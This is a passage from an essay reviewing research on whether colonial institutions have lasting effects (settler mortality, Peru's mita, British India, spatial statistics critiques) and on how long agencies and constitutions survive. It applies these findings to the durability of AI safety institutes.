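Albouy also objected to mixing death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter and so died more often of disease. The data use campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor and have low ratings. The United States and Canada are given peacetime rates of about 15 per thousand, far below the wartime rates there. This makes poor countries look deadlier and so biases the results towards the theory.

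Dropping the 36 borrowed rates barely changes the simple relationship between mortality and institutions, but the relationship weakens once Albouy controls for geography. When he also marks which rates come from campaigns or from African labourers, it weakens further and is no longer statistically significant, even without the geographic controls. The main estimate divides mortality's effect on income by its effect on the institutions rating, so it becomes unreliable when the effect on the rating may be close to zero. If doubling mortality lowers both log income and the rating by 0.4, the estimate is that one point on the rating raises log income by 1. If the rating falls by only 0.02, the estimate is 20, and if the data cannot exclude a slight rise in the rating, the estimate could even be negative. Most of Albouy's strictest tests could not rule out any value for the effect of institutions.

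Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that Albouy had dropped almost 60 percent of their sample, even though doctors, armies and life insurers of the time had left plenty of evidence about the regions he excluded. They argued that campaigns in the data involved little fighting and that he had misclassified at least ten of them. They proposed capping every death rate at 250 per thousand as a different way to handle implausibly high figures. A leading nineteenth-century authority had suggested that level for the unhealthiest places. With the cap, mortality predicts institutions more strongly in the full sample, and the effect of one rating point on log income is 0.82 instead of 0.94. Albouy's results also depend heavily on the Gambia, which had a very high death rate but a good rating. Capping the rates or leaving out the Gambia restores the relationship among his 28 countries, although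 the classification of campaigns still matters in the smallest samples.

Albouy agrees that West Africa and the Caribbean were clearly unhealthy for Europeans, and the cap is a reasonable way to stop one epidemic from dominating the results. But it also removes much of the variation within Africa, so the estimate relies more on comparisons between regions such as West Africa and New Zealand, which also differ in climate, trade, earlier history and much else. The 0.94 estimate is therefore a good deal less certain than its published standard error suggests.

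#### Rules or people?

Other critics accept that colonisation had lasting effects but dispute what lasted. Edward Glaeser and three co-authors argued in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that settlers brought education and skills, which economists call human capital, as well as their laws. On this view, colonies with many settlers became rich because their people were better educated, and good institutions may have followed from that.

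Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson (2014), in *Institutions, Human Capital, and Development*, reviewed historical evidence on the colonisation of the Americas and concluded that Europeans had brought more education per person to the extractive colonies than to the settler colonies. In their account, Americans are now better educated than Peruvians because institutions in the United States later supported mass schooling.

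When researchers compare countries without accounting for institutions, an extra year of average schooling appears to raise a country's income by 25 to 35 percent. Studies of individual workers usually find that a year of schooling raises earnings by only 6 to 10 percent, so the national estimate probably includes the effect of something else. Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson used the activity of Protestant missionaries, who founded many schools, as an instrument for education. When they also accounted for the historical causes of institutions, the estimated return to schooling often fell to between 6 and 10 percent, while the estimated effect of institutions persisted.

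The historical answer is more useful than the statistical one because it does not depend on the disputed death rates. The statistical answer relies partly on the same settler mortality data, so some of the same doubts apply to it. Even so, the objection applies well beyond colonies. The first people and the first rules of a new institution usually arrive together, and decades later it is difficult to tell which of them shaped the institution.

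### Forced labour in Peru

The economist Melissa Dell, in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), compared neighbouring districts within Peru because whole countries differ in too many ways to account for. The mita was a forced labour system that the Spanish ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. It required Indigenous communities inside a fixed area to send a seventh of their working-age men each year to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Communities just outside the area were exempt.

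Dell used a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Here the cutoff is the edge of the mita area. In simplified form, her equation is

consumption = a + g × mita + f(location) + other factors,

where "mita" is 1 for a household inside the old boundary and 0 for one outside. The term f(location) describes how consumption changes gradually across the landscape, for example as the ground rises or the nearest city gets further away. That leaves g to measure any sudden jump at the line. If households simply became poorer with every kilometre towards the mines, f(location) would absorb the whole pattern and g would be zero.

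The comparison is fair only if nothing else relevant changed abruptly at the same line. The Spanish drew it to include communities near the mines and people used to high altitudes. Dell therefore left out the stretches where the boundary follows a steep change in the land and concentrated on a part of southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up are similar on both sides. She also found no significant jump at the boundary in the tribute that the Spanish had demanded in 1572, just before the mita began, which makes it less likely that the mita districts were already poorer.

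"The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita" (Dell, 2010) compared areas on either side of the boundary of a colonial forced-labor system. Nearly two centuries after the system was abolished, household consumption was around 25 percent lower inside the old boundary, and stunted growth was around 6 percentage points more common among children. The consumption figure comes from a 2001 survey of only about 1,500 households in 71 districts near the boundary, so its exact size is uncertain. The data on children's height cover far more people and also show worse outcomes inside the boundary.

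Dell's study is especially useful because she followed the gap through the intervening centuries. The Spanish authorities discouraged large private estates, or haciendas, inside the mita area because landowners would have competed with the mines for workers. Parish reports from 1689 show fewer haciendas there than outside, and around 1845 and 1940 haciendas still held a smaller share of the rural population there. Districts inside the boundary also had lower literacy in 1876 and less schooling in 1940. By the start of this century, the government had long since broken up the haciendas, but the old mita districts still had poorer road connections, and their residents were much more likely to be subsistence farmers.

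Dell links haciendas to road building, although economists often blame large estates for holding Latin America back. In her account, the alternative to haciendas in the mita districts was communal land, not small, secure farms. After independence, the government stopped protecting communal land but did not give peasants titles they could enforce. Outsiders seized land, and banditry and revolts followed. Hacienda owners had secure titles and political connections, and used them to get roads built to their estates. Their neighbours could use these roads too. A restriction meant to supply the mines with labour thus affected who could lobby for a road generations later.

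Migration may explain part of the gap. In *Migration as a channel of persistence of the effects of Peru's mining mita*, Carpio and Guerrero (2016) reasoned that a community's surnames stay much the same unless people move in or out. Using a border comparison like Dell's, they found 47 percent fewer surnames in mita districts today, and 65 percent fewer surnames found in only one district. Many men had fled to escape the mines, and few outsiders had reason to move in. If those who left were healthier or more enterprising than those who stayed, some of the modern difference reflects who lives in each place. The mita would still have caused that difference, but building roads would not remove all of it.

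### Land and government in British India

Two studies of India cover the more ordinary administrative choices of who paid the land tax and who governed. In Bengal and several other regions, the British made landlords responsible for the tax and gave them property rights over the land. Elsewhere, they collected it from individual cultivators or village bodies. *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Banerjee and Iyer, 2005) compared districts that had been under these systems in the decades after India's independence in 1947, when state governments were abolishing the landlords' role.

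Areas where cultivators had held the land rights had total crop yields about 16 percent higher and wheat yields about 23 percent higher than the old landlord areas, and their farmers used more irrigation and fertiliser. Banerjee and Iyer also found less investment in public goods in the landlord areas, where fewer villages had schools. Economists who later reclassified some of the districts dispute the gap in yields.

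Banerjee and Iyer used the date of conquest as an instrument because the British might have chosen landlord systems where farming was already difficult. Between about 1820 and 1856, influential officials favoured direct dealings with cultivators, so districts that came under British rule in those years were less likely to get landlords. After the rebellion of 1857, the government came to see landlords as useful allies and favoured them again. The instrument is valid only if the date of conquest did not affect later farming in other ways, for example through the length of British rule.

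In Banerjee and Iyer's account, the productivity gap opened up after 1965, more than a decade after most of the landlords had lost their position. The Green Revolution was then bringing in new seed varieties that needed fertiliser and reliable water. They suggest that landlord rule had left a legacy of class conflict. State governments in those areas put more effort into redistributing land and less into development, so farmers were badly placed to use the new seeds. If they are right, an early difference can stay nearly invisible until a new technology makes it matter, and Acemoglu's lecture suggests the same about AI.

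However, *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India* (Kapur and Kim, 2006) found that areas without landlords had also performed better before independence. Part of the later gap may therefore date from colonial rule, in which case the Green Revolution would explain less of it.

Lakshmi Iyer's *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010) compares areas that the British governed themselves with those they left to Indian princes under British supervision. The directly ruled areas had more productive farms, but this could be because the British had good reason to annex rich land. Iyer therefore used a policy that Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, applied between 1848 and 1856. It allowed the British to annex a princely state if its ruler died without a natural heir. Whether a ruler died without a son in those eight years was largely a matter of chance and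 had little to do with soil quality.

Using these deaths as an instrument, Iyer found no significant difference in farm productivity between directly and indirectly ruled areas, which suggests that the British had picked the better land. Directly ruled areas had less access to schools, health centres and roads after independence. She attributes this gap to the quality of government in the colonial period, since the British could remove a prince who ruled badly but faced little such pressure themselves. Only a handful of states were annexed under the policy, so a few unusual cases could strongly affect the result.

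### How effects outlast an institution

The economist Nathan Nunn, in *The Importance of History for Economic Development* (2009), groups the ways past events affect the present into four channels. The first is institutions, as when a new government keeps an old tax system. The second is culture, which would include the distrust that Banerjee and Iyer describe in landlord districts. The third is knowledge and technology, including the skills Glaeser and his co-authors emphasise. Fourth, a temporary shock can move a society from one stable state, or equilibrium, to another. For example, a farmer with no road to a market has little reason to grow crops for sale, and a government has little reason to build a road where nobody sells anything, so each condition sustains the other even after the event that produced them is over.

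Only the first of these channels requires the original rules to survive, and in Peru and India they mostly did not. Spain's parliament abolished the mita in 1812, 189 years before the survey that Dell used. Within about a decade of independence, India ended the landlords' tax role and the princes' power to govern. Differences in roads, schools, land ownership and perhaps trust outlasted the rules. Dell's results are good evidence that abolishing the mita did not undo its effects. The settler mortality study comes closer to measuring whether institutions themselves last, and in its data, institutions early and late in the twentieth century are related, but only loosely.

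The closest parallel in AI governance is a test method that companies keep using after the institute that developed it has closed. The size of the colonial effects is a poor guide to how much this would matter, because the mita compelled labour for more than two centuries, while the American institute is three years old and works largely through voluntary agreements.

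## How well the colonial findings hold up

Nearly all the colonial studies compare places, and neighbouring places tend to be alike because they share soil, weather, trade routes and often a government. If one district is poor, the next probably is too, so data on the second adds little. Standard statistical formulas assume that every observation adds new information. When researchers apply them to geographic data without adjustment, the results look more certain than they are.

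The economists Conley and Kelly (2024) showed how large the error can be in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. They simulated 250 towns scattered over a square and gave each town two values, a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". They generated the two sets of values separately, so neither could affect the other, but within each set they gave nearby towns similar values, about as similar as in real data. They then tested whether the historical variable predicted the modern outcome.

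Researchers usually test for an effect with the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If the observations are independent and there is no real effect, it exceeds 2 in either direction about 5 percent of the time, so they generally call a value above 2 significant. In the simulation, 38 percent of the t-statistics exceeded 2, 21 percent exceeded 3 and 8 percent exceeded 4. Keeping false positives to 5 percent would have required a threshold of 4.4.

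The variance of an average across the 250 simulated towns was about 20.5 times what it would have been for independent towns, so for estimating that average they provided about as much information as 12 independent ones. The simulation left out a further problem that real maps often have, a broad trend such as the one from north to south in Italy. Two things that both change from north to south will appear related even if they have nothing to do with each other.

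### Thirty results tested again

Conley and Kelly took one main result from each of 30 studies in leading journals and applied a stricter method. They first added a smooth surface to each regression to absorb broad geographic trends, so the historical variable could explain only what remained. They then divided each map into a few large regions, usually four, and used the variation between regions to judge how precise the estimate was, because large regions are much more nearly independent than villages. With four regions, a t-statistic has to exceed about 3.2 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

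They also tested the methods by replacing the real historical variable with random noise that had a similar geographical pattern. A sound method should find a significant effect of noise about 5 percent of the time. The original studies' methods found one 27 percent of the time in the median case, and the stricter method found one between 4 and 9 percent of the time.

Only 2 of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 percent level, and 2 more at the 10 percent level. If none of the 30 effects existed, chance alone would put one or two results below 5 percent and about three below 10 percent. The two that passed at 5 percent, neither of which is about colonial rule, link the Spanish Inquisition to incomes in modern Spain, and traditional tales about tricksters to how much people trust each other.

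Three of the retested studies are among those economists cite most on colonial institutions. In the settler mortality study, adding the smooth surface cut the estimated link between mortality and property rights by more than half. The p-value, the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none, rose to 0.34. For the gap in household consumption at Peru's mita boundary, the p-value was between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on whether Conley and Kelly used five regions or three. They did not retest Dell's finding on children's height. For direct British rule in India, they retested a result about fertiliser use but not the gap in schools and roads that Iyer emphasised.

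Conley and Kelly say they are not trying to disprove any single study. An insignificant result may mean only that the data are too weak to measure an effect. On their reading, the data cannot show whether history's legacies are enormous or "as trivial as most historians suspect". Their test is also strict enough to miss many real effects. Of the 30 p-values, 25 are below 0.5, where pure noise would put about 15. But journals published these studies partly because the original results were strong, and that selection would lower the new p-values even if no effect were real.

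In their review *Colonial Persistence*, Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2025) reply that the problem affects all research on spatial data and that researchers can deal with it in several ways. One, which they take from the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth (2021), is to control for the local conditions that make neighbours alike. Another is to calculate standard errors that allow for similarity between distant places. They cite a study of pre-colonial African states that allowed for similarity at distances of up to 2,000 kilometres. Conley and Kelly retested a result from that study too, and obtained a p-value of 0.16.

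The reply fairly defends the field's methods, but it doesn't restore the original results, some of which became smaller as well as less certain. Kelly's earlier paper *Understanding Persistence* applied three basic checks for spatial trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. A loss of precision alone would have left the estimates about the same size, so the drop suggests that many of the original studies counted broad regional differences as effects of one historical event.

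### Compressed history

The economic historian Gareth Austin made a different objection in 2008, accusing persistence studies of a "compression of history". Fenske and colleagues distinguish two charges in his argument. The first is that the studies skip long periods, as when one relates population density in 1500 to income in 1995 and leaves out everything that happened in between. The second is that they use categories that are too broad, as when economists sort dozens of very different colonies into "settler" and "non-settler" types. Dell had an answer to the first charge because she followed the Peruvian gap through several centuries, but many studies cover only the start and end of the period.

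Jerven and Suesse (2025), in *On the Persistence of Persistence*, filled in part of the gap with the tax revenues of 48 African countries from 1900 to 2015. They counted direct taxes and sales taxes, which a government can collect only if it is able to register people, assess what they owe and make them pay. To compare countries and years, they converted the money into days of work:

tax per person = tax revenue ÷ daily wage ÷ population.

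If a government collects 60 million shillings from 2 million people and the daily wage is 3 shillings, it takes an average of 10 days' wages from each person. Jerven and Suesse treat this figure as a measure of how capable the state is. A high figure doesn't mean the state is fair, since apartheid South Africa was good at collecting taxes.

State capacity was quite persistent. Countries that taxed heavily in the 1950s tended to tax heavily in every other decade, before and after independence. Some countries' rankings did change, however. Angola and Côte d'Ivoire were in the top fifth in 1925 but not in 2010, while Morocco and Namibia collected little in the 1920s and had reached the top fifth by 2010.

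Jerven and Suesse then took six factors that economists have used to explain weak African states and tested each one decade by decade.

| Supposed cause | Expected effect on tax capacity | What the tax records show |
|---|---|---|
| Slave exports before colonial rule | Lower | Lower throughout the period, though less clearly between the world wars when all revenue is counted |
| High settler mortality | Lower | Lower in every decade except the 1930s and 1940s |
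| Centralised states before colonial rule | Higher | No significant link until the 1990s |
| Ethnic divisions | Lower | A significant link in the first decades, none in the 1960s and 1970s, and one again in the 1990s and 2000s |
| British rather than other colonial rule | Higher | Lower until the 1940s, and higher only after 1970 |
| Dense population | Higher | No steady link, and in the 1960s the opposite of the expected one |

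The result for British rule is the strongest evidence against a constant colonial legacy. Economists had argued that Britain's legal system protected property better from the start. But British rule was associated with weaker states in 1930 and stronger ones in 1995. Something between those dates must have mattered, and a study using only data from the 1990s would attribute the whole difference to the colonial period.

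The steady results for settler mortality and slave exports support the persistence literature, but they come from comparisons that don't control for other factors. A factor that stayed the same for a century, such as climate, could produce the same pattern. Albouy disputes the accuracy of the settler mortality figures.

An effect can also be dormant for a long time. *Time-varying persistence*, an essay on the political economy blog Broadstreet, describes research on Greek prefectures where the German army massacred civilians in the Second World War. Before the Greek debt crisis, German cars sold no worse there than elsewhere. During the crisis, when many Greeks blamed Germany for austerity, sales fell further there than in the rest of the country. A researcher who had studied these sales just before the crisis would have concluded that the massacres no longer affected behaviour.

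Legal arrangements can become important in the same way. Fenske and colleagues report that Indigenous communities in Canada without treaties now have average incomes about $7,000 higher than those with treaties. Having no treaty brought no such advantage for a century or more, until the 1982 constitution recognised Aboriginal rights. Communities that had never signed a treaty then had unsettled claims to negotiate over, which strengthened their position against the government. An omission from a founding document could likewise matter little for years, until a court ruling or a new law gives it value.

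### Legacies that faded

India provides the best evidence on whether governments can deliberately remove a colonial legacy. In *The Colonial Legacy in India*, Iyer and Weir (2024) revisited the two Indian studies two decades later, using the same outcomes. They first compared areas the British had governed directly with areas under Indian princes. Fewer villages in the directly ruled areas had had schools, health centres and roads, but by 2001 none of those gaps was statistically significant. They conclude that direct rule's effect on public services had disappeared.

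Their estimates suggest a slower and less complete recovery. In 1991, the share of villages with a middle school was 8.8 percentage points lower in directly ruled areas. The estimated gap was still 8.0 points in 2001, and it was no longer statistically significant mainly because the estimate was less precise. By 2011 it had fallen to 0.6 points. The gap in roads fell from 20.4 points to 10.4 and then disappeared. The estimated gap in high schools was 8.1 points in 2011, slightly larger than in 1991, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Conley and Kelly's warning about insignificant results applies here too. The evidence that the gap closed is good for middle schools and roads but weak for high schools.

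Iyer and Weir attribute the convergence to policies aimed at places that lacked services. A programme that began in the 1970s aimed to put a primary school and safe water within a mile of every village, and to build a paved road to every village of more than 1,000 people. This explanation fits the results, since directly ruled areas had further to catch up. But part of the convergence may simply reflect rising coverage. The share of villages with a primary school rose from 51 percent in 1961 to 88 percent in 2011, and areas can't differ much once nearly every village has a school.

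The effects of the landlord tax system were more persistent. Between 1966 and 1987, the share of farmland under irrigation was about 7 percentage points lower in former landlord areas, but after 1988 the gap was about 1 point. The gap in fertiliser use more than doubled, and total crop yields remained about 20 percent higher in areas without landlords. Iyer and Weir attribute the difference between irrigation and fertiliser to how the government spent its money. Its irrigation programme concentrated on finishing local canals in places that earlier schemes had left out, whereas its fertiliser subsidies were open to all farmers and went disproportionately to richer states.

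That explanation is plausible, but the irrigation gap had closed by the early 1990s, before the programme they mention began in 1997. Their results show that colonial gaps can close within a few decades while others in the same fields widen. The results are less conclusive about which policy was responsible.

In Peru, the effects of forced labour may have faded before it was abolished. In *The long shadow of history?*, Abad and Maurer (2025) studied 500 Indigenous settlements across the country, covering both the mita and the encomienda, an older system that gave individual Spaniards the right to Indigenous people's labour and tribute. Communities under forced labour lost more of their population than others during the first century, but had recovered before independence. For later periods, they found no lasting differences in population, land ownership, literacy, roads or the brightness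 of lights at night.

*The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (2025) describes how the mita, a colonial labour draft, decayed. The Spanish Crown feared the power of the encomienda holders and replaced them with salaried officials. New settlers who needed workers offered wages. Some communities paid silver in place of labour, and others reported suspiciously many newborn girls, because only males had to serve. Above all, families escaped the draft by moving to other communities, since it applied only to a community's natives. Little of the mita was left by the time it was abolished.

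Abad and Maurer challenge Dell's finding of a lasting gap at the boundary of the mita, the colonial forced labour system, arguing that no such boundary existed. Colonial provinces were defined more by groups of people than by territory, and settlement records show communities with and without forced labour mixed together on both sides of Dell's line. When Abad and Maurer used her boundary, they found the same gap in education, but her result on roads did not hold up with data from a different year.

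Other researchers using comparisons like Dell's still find lasting effects. *The Legacy of the Spanish Conquista in the Andes* (Huaroto and Gallego, 2023) reports more social unrest in mita areas since the late eighteenth century. *The Persistent Effects* (Karakas, 2025) reanalysed the mita with machine learning and estimated a larger economic legacy than Dell had. Iyer and Weir cite another study that found the consumption gap was just as large 20 years after the survey Dell used.

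A better statistical technique can't help if the mita boundary is in the wrong place. Random mistakes about which villages sent workers, though, would normally shrink a measured difference rather than create one. If Dell's boundary is wrong, something else must explain why people on one side of it are poorer. Abad and Maurer also acknowledge that migration could have spread the harm evenly across Peru, so that comparing Peruvian communities with each other would not reveal it. The mita is therefore a much less secure example of persistence than it seemed in 2010, but no one has shown that its effects are zero.

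In two cases reviewed by Fenske and colleagues, the effect faded soon after the rule ended. In Shanghai, courts set up in 1869 brought English common law to the British concession, a British-controlled district, while the neighbouring French concession followed a different legal tradition. The two districts diverged in financial development, but the gap shrank after a 1926 agreement put both under Chinese civil law. In Canada, seigneurial tenure, which obliged farmers to pay dues to a local lord, held wages down. The economist Vincent Geloso and his colleagues found that this effect disappeared within two decades of abolition, partly because the farmers had never come to accept servitude as normal.

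Whether people had alternatives also seems to matter. Colonial railways had permanent effects on development in northern Nigeria but no similar effects in the south, where people already had ports and cheaper transport. Some effects of a single policy can also last while others fade. Before 1912, India's opium-growing districts had unusually good irrigation and policing but unusually little spending on education, and only the educational disadvantage remains today.

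Fenske and colleagues explain such cases by arguing that a legacy fades when the mechanism that carried it is missing or disappears. This explanation is reasonable but easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Abad and Maurer acknowledge that no general theory predicts which institutions' effects will outlive them.

### How large a typical effect is

Cases in which the effect faded may also be underreported. In their earlier review, *History Never Really Says Goodbye* (2021), Abad and Maurer wrote that it is extremely difficult to publish a finding that a major historical event had no effect centuries later. If they are right, the average published effect is larger than the true average.

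Sevilla (2021), in *Persistence*, averaged the results of seven well-known papers. Only some of them bear on colonial rule, since their subjects include the African slave trades, the plough and medieval pogroms. Sevilla reran the analyses where the data were available and put the results on a common scale. In the correlational results, a one standard deviation difference in the historical factor was associated, on average, with a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. In the estimates meant to isolate cause and effect, the average was about 0.11.

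In a simple comparison of two variables, 0.28 would mean that the historical factor accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the outcome, and 0.11 would mean about 1 percent. These influences are real but modest, and much weaker than the word "lock-in" implies. Sevilla calls the averages naive because the papers measure different things over different periods. Small samples also exaggerate effects when only significant results get published. Sevilla estimates that a typical significant result from a sample like the one in the study of slave exports and income would be about three times too large.

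Sevilla concludes that the seven papers provide moderate evidence of long-term effects passed down through families. But Conley and Kelly later retested results from five of the seven papers and found none significant at the 5 percent level. Sevilla also leaves open whether such effects usually fade, hold steady or grow, which anyone forecasting how new institutions will develop would need to know.

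### From colonies to AI institutions

There is still a reasonable case for learning from colonies. Colonial rules had effects that outlasted them through channels such as land ownership and skills, which also exist outside empires. Colonial administrators, like the founders of AI institutions, made many choices quickly and with little idea of how later generations would use them.

The colonial findings are hard to apply to AI institutions because they cover much longer periods. *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, which summarizes a review by the political scientists Alexandra Cirone and Tom Pepinsky, says they define historical persistence as effects over a decade or more, a cutoff it calls fairly arbitrary. The first AI safety institutes will not be ten years old until 2033. AI may move fast enough that a few years of heavy use create as much dependence on a technical standard as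 decades did in a colonial economy. But the colonial results can't simply be scaled down to a shorter period. In the African tax records, the apparent effect of British rule changed direction within a century, so a result measured after 200 years reveals little about what to expect after ten.

The colonial studies follow places, whereas AI institutions are organisations. A district in the Andes keeps its land, its roads and many of its families, so old differences between districts can persist. A testing institute can close, merge with another agency or lose its staff, who can take their skills elsewhere. The colonial evidence is therefore more relevant to how an AI institution affects the companies and countries around it than to whether the institution keeps its own character. For example, if one country requires safety testing for ten years and its neighbour does not, the first may still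 have more trained testers long after both have changed their laws.

Another difference is that colonial institutions could coerce people, while the American AI institute depends largely on companies' consent. Abad and Maurer argue that even forced labour decayed once people could move away from it, so a voluntary arrangement should be weaker still, unless it is expensive to leave for other reasons, such as customers insisting on a standard. European law is closer to colonial coercion because a company can escape it only by giving up a large market.

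A lack of cases makes any direct test difficult. Abad and Maurer had 500 settlements, and Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had 64 countries. There are far fewer AI safety institutes, and they are anything but independent. Most began within about two years of each other, belong to the same network and respond to the same new models. If the outcomes of *n* institutes have an average correlation of *r* with each other, then for estimating their average they hold as much information as

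n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With ten institutes and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 ÷ 5.5, or fewer than two. Conley and Kelly's warning about neighbouring towns thus applies to AI institutions more directly than most of the colonial findings do.

Selective survival could also mislead researchers. A place normally still exists whether or not its colonial institutions lasted, so a study can include both kinds, but organisations that close tend to be overlooked. Colonial research has already had a similar problem. Fenske and colleagues note that a widely used map of Christian missions omits more than 90 percent of those that other sources record in Ghana. The missions on such maps tend to be the older and larger ones, and the smaller ones may not have had the same long-run effects. Anyone who studies AI institutions in 2050 from those that still exist will make the same mistake,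 unless someone has kept a list that includes the ones that closed.

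## How long laws, agencies, constitutions and international bodies last

Early research on American government agencies left out many of those that had closed. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside the executive departments in 1923 with those there in 1973. Only 27 of the original 175, or about 15 percent, had disappeared. He concluded that agencies could die but were generally very durable. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found far more deaths. Of the 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 (59 percent) had ended by 1997. The article prints 62 percent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the correct figure.

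### Why the two counts differ

Most of the gap comes from the samples. Kaufman compared a list of agencies from 1923 with one from 1973, so an agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973 appears in neither. Suppose a government founds 100 agencies in 1930 and closes 60 of them by 1960. The 1973 list will include the 40 survivors, and a researcher comparing the two lists will count no closures. The agencies on the 1923 list had also already survived their early years, when the risk of closure may be higher. Lewis followed each agency from its creation. Part of the difference could still be real, because agencies from before 1933 were more often based on a statute, and agencies inside executive departments may be safer than independent ones.

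Kaufman and Lewis also defined an agency's death differently. Kaufman counted an agency as alive as long as an unbroken boundary surrounded its staff, even if its name or tasks changed. Lewis used the list of terminated agencies in the federal government's manual, but excluded those that had only changed their names or moved whole to another department. In his data, an agency dies if the government abolishes it together with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change.

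Under that definition, some reorganisations count as deaths even though the agency's supporters got what they wanted. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four narcotics agencies. The data record four deaths, although people who favoured strict drug enforcement now had a stronger agency. In the 1990s Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines along with most of its work, but most of the staff and functions of the National Biological Service moved to the Geological Survey. Lewis (2004) acknowledges in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that other agencies almost always take over the work, as the Geological Survey did, so he measures how long an agency's structure lasts, not how long its function does. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) draw the same distinction between closing an agency and ending a policy in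 their research on parliamentary governments.

Under Lewis's rule, the US AI Safety Institute still exists, because it stayed inside NIST when its name and mandate changed in 2025. If the government had also moved it to another department, the rule would have counted it as ended. The 59 percent figure is therefore a fair estimate of how often American agencies lose their organisational identity, but a poor estimate of how often their work stops. It also misses agencies that kept their names while their purposes changed.

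### Which agencies closed

Elections strongly affected an agency's risk of closure. In Lewis's estimates, an agency was about two thirds more likely to close in a given year if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress as it was under divided government. It more than tripled when an agency was created while one party controlled both and the other party later controlled both. Wars also led to closures, because presidents reorganised the government to fight them.

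The American institute began in 2023 under a Democratic president and a Republican House. From January 2025, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers. Lewis's simpler model implies that the new president's party and the move to unified government together multiplied its yearly risk of closure by

1.68 × 1.95 = 3.3.

The institute also had no founding statute to protect it. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action, since abolishing them usually takes another law. The institute's survival is one case and can't test the model, but its mandate changed when the model would have predicted an unusually high risk of closure.

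Political turnover also affects how long agencies last outside the United States. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better.

#### Protection from the president

Congress sometimes designs an agency to give the president less control over it. Lewis examined five protections: creation by statute, exemption from the president's power to reorganise the government, freedom from the usual White House budget review, fixed terms for the agency's leaders, and limits on how many of those leaders can belong to one party. His second study covers almost the same agencies as the first, 250 of which had ended.

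He modelled the logarithm of each agency's lifespan, so his coefficients convert into multipliers. The coefficient for statutory creation is 0.49, and

e^0.49 = 1.63.

For an agency with none of the features in his model, the expected median life is 9.6 years. Creating the agency by statute raises this to about 15.6 years. Party balance multiplies expected life by about 3.2, and freedom from budget review multiplies it by about 4.1. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95 percent range for party balance runs from 1.1 to more than 9. Fixed terms multiply expected life by 1.5, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

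Exemption from reorganisation has the largest multiplier, nearly 12, but the weakest support, because only one exempt agency in the data ended (the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare). The president's reorganisation power lapsed in the 1980s after a Supreme Court decision, so the exemption no longer protects agencies. A founding feature can therefore lose its value without any change to the founding document.

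Lewis also reports that creation by statute raises an agency's chance of lasting fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and its chance of lasting fifty years by 20 to 30 points. The fifteen-year estimate is consistent with his main coefficients, but the fifty-year estimate looks too large, because a multiplier of 1.63 in that model cannot produce a gap of more than 14 points at any age.

Other things being equal, an agency run by a board or commission had about half the expected life of one with a single head. Fixed terms and party balance, which usually go with boards, more than made up for this. These results don't support the idea that a board by itself would protect a new AI body.

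#### Does the design cause the survival?

Lewis's explanation for the pattern is that the views of the median member of Congress change slowly, while a new president may want something very different from the last one. An agency under close presidential control follows each new president and eventually adopts policies that Congress dislikes enough to close it. An agency protected from that control stays closer to what Congress wants.

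Fixed terms and party balance make an agency almost no harder to close legally, so if they still predict survival, difficulty of abolition can't be the only reason protected agencies last. The reasoning is good, but the evidence that fixed terms predict survival is weak. Lewis also had no measure of what agencies did, and had to assume that protected ones produced policies closer to Congress's preferences.

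A more serious problem is that strong support might produce both the protection and the long life. If farmers, banks and both parties want an agency, Congress is more likely to protect it and less likely to close it later. Lewis controls for the type of work an agency does and whether government was divided at its founding. He also tried other measures, such as the size of the majority, but these describe the general political situation. He concedes that the ideal measure would be support from each agency's own clients, which he did not have.

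Lewis also cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast on the National Labor Relations Board, whose members serve fixed terms. Presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the board through new appointments. The board's structure survived each time, but its decisions could then follow the new president's wishes.

### Constitutions, and the risk in a single year

Constitutions usually have the strongest legal protection a country can give, yet only half last more than nineteen years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. Their project began with some 760 national constitutions adopted since 1789, the University of Illinois News Bureau reported. They count a constitution as ended when a new one replaces it or a government suspends it, but not when it is amended.

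Nineteen years is a median here, and it implies a lower yearly risk than a mean of the same length would. Assume that the risk is the same every year. If 19 years were the mean life, the yearly risk would be

1 ÷ 19 = 5.3 percent,

and the chance of lasting ten years would be

(1 − 0.053)^10 = 58 percent.

For a median of 19 years, the yearly risk *p* has to leave half the constitutions alive after 19 years:

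(1 − p)^19 = 0.5, so p = 3.6 percent.

The chance of lasting ten years is then (1 − 0.036)^10, or 69 percent.

Other figures from the same project are easy to confuse with this one. An early draft by Elkins and colleagues gives an average life of fifteen years, and the news bureau gives an average age of sixteen. A few very long lives usually pull the mean lifespan above the median, but these averages are lower, probably because they count each constitution still in force as if it had ended on the day of the count. Cambridge University Press's online description of Elkins and colleagues' book gives the median as nine years, apparently a misprint for nineteen.

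Haiti and the Dominican Republic account for about 7 percent of all constitutions since 1789, so these two countries noticeably influence any worldwide figure.

#### The risk changes with age

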